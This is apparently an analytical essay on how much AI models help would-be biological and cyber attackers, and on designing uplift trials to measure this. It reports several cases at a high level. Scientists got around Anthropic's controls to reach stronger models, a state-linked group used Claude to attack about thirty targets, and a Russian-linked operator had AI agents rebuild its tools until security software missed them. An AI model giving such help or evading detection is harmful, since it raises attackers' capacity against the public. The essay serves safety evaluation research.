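The help described was mostly ordinary research assistance. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had restricted the work to its weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models mainly provided clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. In another case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. This saved a lot of time, but the scientist might well have written a similar application without AI.

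Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who warns against treating the cases as proof of secret weapons programmes. All the pathogens were existing threats to public health, so studying them was not suspicious. Military institutes, including those in the United States, also do defensive research. Koblentz accepts that the scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's controls could mean they wanted secrecy, but they may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would need to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions.

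Five cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable can't show that skilled people pose most of the danger, even if some of the work was hostile. Anthropic's automated filters target information that would help novices recreate known weapons, so an amateur's request is more likely to end with a refusal than with weeks of assistance. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search focused on such institutions will mainly find trained scientists, regardless of who else is using the models.

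A case involving conventional weapons gives clearer evidence that AI can supply a missing skill to people who already have most of the others. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. The group already had its own hardware and expertise. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Many biosecurity specialists worry about people with similar partial expertise, but this project needed software, which AI can write, rather than laboratory work. There is no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

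*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), however, reports a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Respondents thought the chief threat from AI was that it makes weapons easier for less-skilled actors and states to obtain.

### What hackers have gained

Hacking provides much more evidence about real attackers, because attacks are common and developers can watch some of them happen. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected less skilled attackers to gain most in tricking people into giving up information, though from a low base. It expected highly capable states to be best placed to use AI for advanced attacks, because they had the expertise, money and data.

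Both kinds of attacker have since used AI extensively. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty targets. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic later found that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. It judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

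Less skilled attackers seem to have gained more in that comparison, because a state could already employ a team. But states also gained. An operator linked to Russian espionage used AI to rebuild its hacking tools automatically whenever security software detected them. Defenders could previously slow such an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, but automatic rebuilding made that defence much weaker.

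Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared skill and risk across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's ability to help and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill was one component of the score, and its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest. They concluded that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled.

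The correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. A skilled attacker who would have caused the same damage anyway could score highly. Claude also graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which is probably unreliable, and errors in the grades would tend to hide a stronger relationship. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it omits people who avoided detection, perhaps the most skilled.

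The same data suggest that the ability to automate attacks with AI matters separately from hacking skill. The Chinese campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its system let the AI carry out long stretches of the attack by itself, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Someone who can build such a system may gain far more from AI than an equally good hacker who uses AI as a chatbot.

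Anthropic considers AI's ability to find new ways into software dangerous, but sees a greater risk in attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack. If that is right, AI has so far done more to spread existing skills and save labour than to extend what the best attackers can do. AI may also reduce the need for determination. The operator linked to Russian espionage designed its software agents to keep reworking its tools until security products no longer detected them, which would otherwise require a patient person.

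Biology is unlikely to follow the same course as quickly. An AI agent can test an attack on a computer in seconds, see why it failed and try again at almost no cost. A failed biology experiment can take weeks and use up materials, and someone usually has to do it by hand. Hacking shows that AI can make up for a lack of skill where it can do the work itself, but it can't yet do that in most laboratories.

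### Who gains most at work

Studies of ordinary jobs often find that AI helps weaker performers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and novices and less-skilled agents solved 34% more, but the most experienced agents hardly changed. The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, so it could pass on what the best agents already did.

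In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 highly educated management consultants realistic tasks. GPT-4 raised the quality of work by 43% among those who had scored below average beforehand and by 17% among those who had scored above average. On another task, chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, as some followed bad advice that looked convincing.

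The pattern reversed when people had to decide for themselves what advice to seek and which of it to follow. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average it made no clear difference to their businesses, but the half who had been doing better improved by roughly 15% to 20%, while those who had been struggling did roughly 10% worse.

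*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), which seemed to be the study most relevant to scientific work, reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists and did little for the bottom third. In 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data, so the study is not usable evidence that top scientists gain most.

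The remaining studies suggest that the type of task matters at least as much as the person. Weaker performers catch up when the task is well defined and the model is good at it, as in customer support or the written virus protocol. Stronger performers may pull ahead when they must choose the problem, judge the advice and act on it over months. Planning and carrying out a biological attack would be more like running a business than answering customers' questions. But none of these workers was trying something that almost always fails, so the sizes of their gains can't be applied to attackers.

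### Gaining first and gaining most

People with the most relevant expertise probably become dangerous first. The tests in which specialists got further than other biologists support this, at least for planning. But part of the claim is true almost by definition, because if AI helps everyone by a similar amount, whoever was nearest to success will get there first.

It is less clear whether skilled people gain most, and the answer depends on who counts as skilled. General biologists seem to gain more than specialists on written work, because the model can supply specialist knowledge that the generalists lack. There is no good comparison between general biologists and novices. OpenAI's 2024 study was too small to provide one, and the gains Zhang and colleagues found among novices can't be compared with the 1.97-fold gain among PhDs because the tasks and scoring were different.

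I would guess that AI gives the most uplift to biologists who have sound laboratory skills but no experience of the particular work an attack requires, rather than to novices or leading virologists. A model can give these biologists much of the knowledge they lack, and they are better able than novices to notice its mistakes and carry out its advice. I infer this from written plans and from work in other fields. It would be wrong if laboratory skills transferred poorly between kinds of biology, or if better models could guide novices through laboratory work as well as they now write protocols for specialists.

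## Why rare large effects are hard to detect

If a large gain reaches only a few participants, a trial that compares averages will usually miss it, and so will many trials several times the size. Recruiting more skilled people would therefore not be enough to settle who gains most from AI.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 uplift studies they had run or were running. Seven of the studies tried to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, whereas studies of this size are suited to finding gains that many participants share.

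### Statistical power

Even if AI has no effect, the two arms of a trial will differ a little, because chance will put slightly more capable or luckier people in one of them. Researchers therefore calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If it is less than 5%, they usually call the gap statistically significant. This rule limits false alarms to about one in twenty, but it does not limit missed effects. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

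When each participant either passes or fails, a good approximation for the sample they need is:

**people per arm = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²**

Here p is the mean of the two arms' true success rates and d is the difference between them. The product p(1 − p) measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. The constant 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for a test for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, a fertility trial, used the same approximation. Treatment was expected to raise the success rate from 40% to 50%, so the trial needed about 388 patients per arm before allowing for dropouts.

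Because the formula squares the difference, halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample.

### How averaging dilutes a large gain

Consider again the model that raises 1% of people from a 5% to a 55% chance of success and does nothing for anyone else. The sample needed depends on how many of the participants are people whom the model helps:

| Share of participants whom the model helps | Average success rate with the model | People needed per arm |
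|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 10% | 10% | 440 |
| 50% | 30% | 36 |
| 100% | 55% | 13 |

An unselected trial with 31,000 people per arm would include about 310 of the relevant people in each arm, which is 24 times as many as a trial restricted to them would need. The rest of each arm would produce about 1,500 successes unrelated to the model, and chance variation in that number can hide the roughly 155 successes that the model adds. If nobody could do the task without AI, there would be no unrelated successes, and about 1,400 people per arm would be enough.

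The median study in the interviews would have about 55 people per arm if it had two equal arms. If 5% of participants succeeded without the model, a study of that size could reliably detect an increase only if the success rate with the model were at least about 24%. If the model added 50 percentage points to some people's chances of success and didn't help the rest, it would have to help nearly four in ten participants for the study to reliably detect the effect.

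The approximation is less accurate for small samples because it assumes that the gap between the arms follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit when only a handful of people succeed. Fisher's exact test avoids this by counting every way the successes could have fallen between the arms. With 13 people per arm, it has about 76% power to detect the jump from 5% to 55%, and it needs 14 per arm to reach 80%. Hong and colleagues had planned to use a bell-curve test in their laboratory trial, but so few participants succeeded that they switched to Fisher's test before learning who had used AI.

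A larger sample doesn't help if researchers also require the average gain to be large. In the Amazon study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. On the scale where graders estimated a plan's chance of success from 0% to 100%, the average had to rise by at least ten points. If the model had added 50 points to the plans of one participant in twenty and nothing to the rest, the average would have risen by 2.5 points, too little to count as material however many people took part. At least a fifth of participants would have had to gain 50 points to reach the threshold.

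Gupta and colleagues also required the uplift to appear in two comparisons. One compared plans that people wrote from scratch with and without the model, and the other compared the same people's plans before and after they got it. If two independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time. For each type of weapon, each of the three groups had 35 to 49 people. A model could fail these strict criteria and still help a few people a great deal, though one that meets them probably does help people broadly.

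### Samples that miss the people who matter

A small random sample may not include anyone the model helps. If such people are 1% of the population, a random sample of 77 people will include none of them 46% of the time. A sample needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That person would still fail 45% of the time, and if they passed, their result would look the same as anyone else's pass.

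A study that finds no successes among 77 people cannot confidently rule out a true success rate of almost 4%, because at that rate a group of 77 would still have no successes about one time in twenty. If 4% of the roughly 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training in Righetti's estimate could succeed, that would be 6,000 people.

The expert trials are much smaller. All 12 protocols that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview contained at least two fatal errors, but by the same reasoning, up to 22% of similar biologists might have written a protocol without a fatal error. This estimate assumes that these biologists were typical of the attackers of concern, which nobody can check.

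### What the novice trial could have found

Hong and colleagues had about 77 people per arm, and 6.6% of the control arm completed the core tasks. The formula implies that they could reliably detect a rise of about 16 percentage points or more, to at least 23%. They tested only for improvement, which lowers the minimum to about 14 points. Either threshold would require AI to more than triple the completion rate.

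The researchers had planned for a result that would be easier to detect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. But only 18% of the control arm assembled the DNA, for example, when they had expected 58.5%.

The researchers calculated after the trial that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. A doubling would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a tripling would raise it to about 17%. The approximation gives slightly lower power, about 34% and 66%. By either method, the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling of the completion rate. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

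Suppose AI had raised one novice in ten to a 55% chance of completing the tasks and had not helped the others. The average completion rate would have risen to about 11%, and the trial would have missed the effect more than 70% of the time.

The result does limit how common large gains could have been. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded, so the arm's true completion rate was probably no higher than about 13%. If so, at most about 23% of such novices could have had a 55% chance of finishing, even if the others had no chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give most novices large gains, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they did so for one person in twenty or one in a hundred.

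Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their laboratory pilot at Los Alamos that it makes no sense to seek statistical power in uplift studies, because nobody currently uses these studies to get a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather use the studies to describe how AI changes what people do.

Describing each participant's results in detail could reveal what an average hides, such as one person who gets unusually far. A few such people can be strong evidence that the model helped if researchers already know that unaided success is extremely rare. If one person in 1,000 could succeed without AI, two or more successes among 77 people would happen by chance only 0.3% of the time. But when researchers don't know the unaided rate, they can't tell whether a participant succeeded because of the model or because of talent. Developers also make yes-or-no decisions about releases, and a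 study that finds no effect can reassure them only if it had enough statistical power to detect one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports make clear what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough power to show.

### Why subgroups need more people

Researchers can compare uplift between groups within the sample, such as people with and without prior training, using what statisticians call a test of interaction. But it is harder to establish that uplift differs between two groups than that there is any uplift.

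If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the uplift estimate from each half has twice the variance (a measure of chance error) of the estimate from the whole sample. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference between the halves therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and a back-pain trial, *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, both use this rule. *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, from another back-pain trial, notes that detecting a difference twice as large as the overall effect takes no extra people.

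The multiplier is larger when the groups are unequal. It rises from four to about 11 if the subgroup is 10% of the sample, and to about 100 if it is 1%.

A trial would need about 200 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the laboratory trial's cell-growing task, which was almost 14 points. It would need about 800 per arm, ten times as many as took part, to detect an equally large difference in uplift between the more and less experienced halves of its sample. Hong and colleagues found no trait that clearly changed AI's effect, but this is weak evidence that no such trait exists because their trial was so small. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, medical researchers often face the same problem, because few trials have enough power to test interactions and a null result can give a false sense that a treatment works equally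 well for everyone.

Even careful planners can overlook this. The fertility trial's planners expected about 425 patients per arm to be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the treatment's effect between two groups of patients. But they needed nearly that many to detect a ten-point effect overall. If the groups are equal in size, the trial's power to detect that difference is only about 30%.

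The penalty is much smaller when one group gets nearly all of the gain, because the difference between groups is then far larger than the average effect. It is hard to know which trait distinguishes the people the model helps, but if researchers in the 1% example had recorded it, a test of interaction would need about 1,300 people per arm, compared with 31,000 for a test of the average.

Which group benefits most can also depend on the measure used. One group may gain more as a ratio and another in percentage points, as the graduates and biologists do in Righetti's scenario, so two researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends that investigators choose the measure before analysing the results.

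### What searching for subgroups does to false positives

A researcher who doesn't know which trait matters may test many of them. If AI helps everyone equally and the researcher runs 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must meet a 0.25% threshold, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% threshold for any new claim that AI caused an effect. With that threshold, the unselected trial in the 1% example would need about 53,000 people per arm instead of 31,000. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but at a given sample size they make a real effect in a small group easier to miss.

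Some subgroup findings in medicine have been hard to believe. In the CLASS stroke trial, a drug appeared to reduce the odds of a bad outcome by 38% among 545 patients with one type of stroke. Among the other 808 patients, those odds were 15% higher with the drug, although that increase could easily have been due to chance. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* argues that researchers should have been able to explain both the apparent benefit and the apparent harm before starting another trial. A claim that AI helps biologists but hinders chemists would also need an explanation for both effects.

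Researchers often don't run a formal test of interaction, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups. Reviews cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* found that 13% of medical trials reported one in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006. Without this test, a researcher who finds a significant effect in biologists but not in novices might conclude that biologists gain more, even though the two effects are similar and the novice group was just smaller. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends following up a convincing subgroup result with a new trial large enough to test that subgroup.

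### Nobody takes the same test twice

All these calculations concern groups. No trial, however large, can measure how much AI helps each individual, because nobody makes the same attempt both with and without it. A large enough trial shows the full range of results in each arm, but not how any participant would have done in the other arm. *Inequality in treatment benefits* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2017), a paper on medical trials, shows that researchers can generally only put upper and lower bounds on the share of people who benefit.

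The same team gives an example in *Constructing a Confidence Interval for the Fraction Who Benefit from Treatment* (2017). In it, 50% of patients do well without treatment and 75% do well with it. If the treatment harms nobody, it must have helped 25% of patients. But it might have helped the 50% who would otherwise have done badly and harmed another 25% who would have done well without it. Either way, the success rates would be 50% in the untreated arm and 75% in the treated arm.

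In the laboratory trial, 69% of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Ignoring chance error, AI could have turned failure into success for anywhere between 14% and 45% of participants. At the upper end, it would also have turned success into failure for 31%. If AI caused nobody to fail, the share it helped would be exactly 14%, but that assumption is risky because some participants followed bad advice from the models.

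The core tasks give a tighter limit. Only 5.2% of the AI arm completed them, so within this sample AI turned failure into success for at most 5.2% of people. That does not rule out an effect on the 1% who might matter.

Chance error widens the bounds further. Huang and colleagues applied their method to a trial of a stroke treatment with 500 patients, more than three times as many as in the laboratory trial. The 95% confidence interval for the share of patients who benefited was 1% to 18% when the outcome was death within 30 days, and 3% to 86% when it was disability after 180 days.

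### What the best results can reveal

Many studies give participants a score instead of a pass or fail, so researchers can compare the best results as well as the averages. They might compare the 95th percentile, the score that only the top 5% of an arm exceeds. If it is higher with AI, the best results have improved, but the people who were already best may not have gained the most, or gained at all.

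In an invented example, five people represent equal parts of a population. AI could have either of two effects on them:

| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI if everyone gains | Score with AI if one person gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Five people might score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 without AI, and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 with it, either because everyone gained ten points or because the lowest scorer gained 50 and the others gained nothing. In both cases, a trial would find a ten-point rise in the average, the median and the top score. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes more generally that the difference between two groups at a given percentile is usually not a percentile of the individual gains.

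If AI left everyone in the same order, so that whoever would do best without it would also do best with it, researchers could work out individual gains. Economists call this condition rank invariance, and *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) sets out the method. But the dispute over skilled attackers is partly about whether AI preserves the order. Claude Mythos 5, for example, may have changed it when two generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair. Without rank invariance, researchers can calculate only bounds, which are often too wide to be informative, according to *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014).

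A developer can estimate how many people could reach a dangerous level of skill by comparing the share of participants in each arm who reach it, without knowing how much each person gained. Individual gains matter when some people are more likely to attack than others, because the developer then needs to know who has reached that level.

Gupta and colleagues recorded something close to such a share. Experts rated 19% of the biology plans written with the model as showing expert-level instruction, even though the average uplift in biology was not material. But the researchers applied this rating only to those plans, so the figure doesn't show how much the model raised the share.

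Comparing the best results also takes large samples, because few participants produce them. The top 5% of a 50-person arm is two or three people. A sample of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody from the top 5% of the population it comes from. The best protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same number of fatal errors, but with groups of 10 and 12, this is weak evidence about how the most capable users of the two models would compare.

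The choice of statistical test also affects whether a rare large effect is detected. Gupta and colleagues compared plans written from scratch with the Wilcoxon test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. An outstanding plan gets the same top rank however far ahead of the others it is. According to *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021), the Wilcoxon test mainly responds to the average effect, while the related Stephenson test is more sensitive to a few very large gains. The Stephenson test takes every possible group of a small fixed size, such as six participants, and counts how often the group's best scorer had the treatment.

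Such tests can show that at least a certain number of participants gained more than a given amount. To test the claim that no more than five people gained over ten points, a researcher sets aside the five best results in the AI arm, subtracts ten points from that arm's other results and compares the arms again. If the AI arm is still ahead by more than chance can explain, more than five people must have gained over ten points. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) extends this approach by combining several tests.

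A ranking test cannot detect an effect that produces only one or two exceptional results. If AI has no effect and the arms are equal in size, the best result will come from the AI arm half the time, and the best five will all come from it about 3% of the time. At least the top five results must therefore all come from people with AI before their ranks alone are significant at the 5% level, or the top six if the test also allows for the possibility that AI makes people perform worse. This is true however many people take part.

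### When a few attacks cause most of the harm

Even a precise measure of success would leave the damage per success uncertain. Deaths from biological attacks probably follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks kill ten people and the remaining one kills a million. The mean is about 1,010 deaths per attack. A record of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of including no million-death attack, in which case its average would be ten. If it included one, its average would be about 10,000. Neither figure is close to the true mean, and the record would need about 98,000 attacks for the typical error in its average to fall to 10%.

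For ordinary data, the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data makes the average ten times as precise. With a heavy enough tail, the error falls more slowly. For example, if the share of attacks that kill more than x people is proportional to 1/x^1.5, a tenfold gain in precision takes about a thousand times as much data. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but that limit is far above the toll of any attack on record.

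Statisticians often respond to extreme values by using medians or other percentiles instead of averages. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) recommends percentiles of individual effects partly because outliers distort them less. Percentiles work well for estimating what a typical participant gains but poorly for estimating catastrophic harm. In the example, the attacks at the median and the 99th percentile each kill ten people, yet one attack in a thousand accounts for 99% of the expected deaths.

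Records of real attacks are also too short to reveal a rare large effect. If AI raised the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, roughly as in Righetti's scenario, detecting the change with 80% power would take more than 1,200 years of records with AI and as many without it.

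## How to design a study of skilled and persistent attackers

A trial that compares the average results of two groups would need hundreds or thousands of trained biologists to detect a large gain in a few of them, and nobody could recruit that many. A smaller study can do better if researchers test the same people with and without AI, give them reasons to keep trying and score how far they get. These choices sometimes conflict, because testing the same people twice reduces the number of participants the most but suits short tasks, and persistence takes time to measure.

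### Choosing who takes part

Researchers must first describe the attacker. For example, the description "a biologist with a PhD, working alone, with several months to spend" determines whom to recruit, whether participants may collaborate and how long the study should last.

Real attackers won't volunteer, so every participant is a stand-in. Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a later version of their interview study, notes that the stand-ins' motives and incentives differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Limited budgets make participants even less like the people they stand in for. One researcher they interviewed had studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

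A degree is a weak guide to laboratory skill, since some biologists do only computational work for their doctorates. A day-long practical test would measure skill directly, but it would also leave fewer participants. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with only a little training for their study of attack planning. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and had 527 participants after checking each registrant by hand. A study of skilled attackers would need a much higher minimum skill level, and it should exclude people who already do the tested work routinely, unless they are the attackers it is meant to represent.

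The test scores can also improve the randomisation. Suppose four of 20 participants are outstanding. Simple randomisation into two arms of ten puts all four in the same arm about 9% of the time and splits them three to one about 50% of the time. Stratified randomisation prevents this by sorting people into bands of similar skill and then randomising within each band. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* recommends using only a few such variables, each strongly related to the outcome. Here the obvious candidates are laboratory skill and skill with AI. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people came in the morning or the afternoon, to manage bench space. With 153 participants, chance balanced the arms well anyway, but it may not balance them in a study of 20 experts.

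If the threat is a team, the study should randomise whole teams, because members will share the model's output with each other. The sample size is then the number of teams, so 60 people in teams of three give a sample of 20. The members of each team should also have different skills, since the advantage of a team is that one person can do what another can't.

### Comparing each person with themselves

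Experts vary so much that differences between them can hide the effect of AI. A crossover design removes most of this variation. Each participant does one task with AI and a matched task without it, and half of them use AI first. Researchers then analyse the difference between each person's two scores. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that such a trial needs at most half as many participants as a two-arm trial, and usually fewer, because one person's results tend to vary less than results from different people.

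For a continuous outcome, such as a score, and no lasting influence of the first task on the second, the saving is:

**people in a crossover = people in a two-arm trial × (1 − r) / 2**

Here r is the correlation between a person's two scores. The formula divides by two because everyone serves in both arms, and multiplies by (1 − r) to account for how well one score predicts the other. *The effect of aqueous extract of Iranian oak (Quercus brantii)*, a trial in patients with a blood disorder, used this formula with a correlation of only 0.2. The formula still cut the required sample from 77 patients to 35, including an allowance for dropouts.

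A cheaper alternative is to keep two arms but give everyone a test beforehand and adjust the final scores for it. If the test correlates with the final score at r, the trial needs (1 − r²) times as many people:

| Correlation r | Two arms | Two arms, adjusted for an earlier test | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 91 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 51 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 19 | 5 |

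The crossover figures assume that AI helps everyone by a similar amount. If it helps a few people much more than the rest, scores without AI predict scores with AI less well, so r falls and the crossover does less to reduce the number of participants needed. With a pass-or-fail outcome, only people who pass one task and fail the other provide information about the effect, so a crossover still provides little information if almost everybody fails both tasks.

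### Order and carry-over

People usually do better on a second task because they have practised. Suppose AI adds ten points to a score, and practice adds five to the second score. People who start without AI appear to gain 15 points from it, and people who start with it appear to gain five. If half the participants follow each order, the average is ten, which is the correct effect of AI.

Everyone in Gupta and colleagues' crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plan with it on the second. No group revised a plan without the model, so the estimate of how much the model improves an existing plan also includes any improvement from the second day of work itself.

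Balanced orders don't protect against carry-over, which happens when the benefit of AI help lasts into the next task. If people who begin with AI learn something that raises their next score by four points, their apparent gain falls from five points to one, and the overall estimate falls from ten to eight. Drug trials deal with this by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, although *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* found no such waiting period in a quarter of the trials it reviewed. Waiting wouldn't help much in an uplift study, because people don't reliably forget a technique in a few weeks. The second task has to be equally difficult but require different knowledge, and only pilot testing can establish that.

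Researchers also can't count on detecting carry-over in the results. They test for it by comparing the combined scores of people who followed different orders, so differences between people no longer cancel out. With 20 participants, a standard deviation of 20 points and r of 0.7, they could reliably detect carry-over only if it were about 46 points or more.

Crossovers can also lose the participants who matter most. The design helps recruitment in Parkinson's trials because everyone gets the treatment at some point, but in a study of AI it also means that everyone has to work without AI for part of the time. From August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 experienced software developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or banned AI for each of more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held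 back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

The newly recruited developers finished tasks 4% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers its estimates unreliable and probably too low, since the people and tasks missing from the study are likely to be those with the largest gains. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It is considering remedies such as shorter and more intense experiments, higher pay and tasks chosen by the researchers. A study of biologists should probably use all of these, and should report how many eligible people declined and why.

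### Giving people a reason to persist

Hourly pay rewards participants for attending. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and their participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. But an attacker cares only about success, so a study would match that motive more closely if it paid a large sum for a verified result and a smaller one for each difficult step.

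*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that bonuses also give people in the control arm a reason to cheat. Cheating is easier than in a drug trial, because AI is much easier to obtain than an experimental drug. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Larger rewards might tempt more people. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two arms and an amnesty at the end, when people could confess without penalty. People who confessed would have to keep their bonuses, or they would have little reason to confess.

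A longer study tests persistence only if people are free to stop. If participants can choose their hours over several months and quit when they like, researchers can record when each person gives up. They could then detect whether AI keeps people going after failures that would otherwise have made them quit, which fixed sessions can't show. Those who quit must stay in the analysis as people who didn't finish, because dropping them would mean comparing people who persisted with AI to people who persisted without it, and those two groups may differ in other ways.

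A study of skilled and persistent attackers can't easily use a crossover design, in which each participant works under both conditions. Nobody wants to repeat a six-month project, and participants would learn too much from the first attempt that they could use in the second. For long projects, it works better to compare two separate groups and test participants' skills beforehand, though this requires more participants.

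### Training and tools

A determined attacker would also learn to use AI well. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might show little uplift now but much more after six months of practice. The four-hour course in the laboratory trial was general and used no examples from the study's own tasks. A study of skilled attackers should give participants more training, perhaps two weeks of supervised practice on unrelated laboratory problems, including practice in using photographs and checking doubtful answers. Both arms should get the training so that it doesn't become part of the measured effect.

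How much training participants should get depends on whether the study is meant to measure how well users exploit a model today or how well they will exploit it a few years after its release. Another interviewee complained that people confuse the two. Researchers can test ordinary users to measure the first and heavily trained users to get a rough estimate of the second.

Both arms should also have the tools a real attacker would have. The laboratory trial banned outside help, which isolated the models' effect but made both arms less realistic. Researchers could allow outside help in both arms and keep the model as the only planned difference. But a stranger on a forum may pass a chatbot's answer to the control arm, so it would be safer to let both arms question a human consultant for a limited number of hours. AI may add less when a person can ask an expert, so a study without that option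 could overstate AI's value.

### Scoring progress instead of rare success

If almost nobody finishes, the number of finishers is not very informative. Completion time is more informative because it separates someone who needed two weeks from someone who needed seven, and those who never finish still count as having taken at least the full period. But participants should work on one task at a time. In the laboratory trial, participants worked on several at once, so Hong and colleagues treated time as a measure of overall efficiency rather than speed at any one task. METR had similar trouble with developers who ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

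Measuring intermediate steps helps when few participants finish a task. Hong and colleagues defined a milestone for every task in advance, but most of these milestones came too late to distinguish participants who had made a good start from those who had hardly begun. Researchers should spread the steps across the whole task. They should also check the steps against what participants did, as Rodriguez and colleagues later did with the laboratory notebooks.

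Progress through easy steps doesn't make an attack more likely if a hard one still stops everybody. Researchers should therefore identify the step that is hardest for skilled people before the trial and report results for it separately. A pilot with similar participants would show which step that is and whether the scoring is realistic. On the second day, Hong and colleagues had to add an easier standard for measuring liquids, and they later lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They made both changes without knowing which arm would benefit, but a larger pilot could have made the changes unnecessary.

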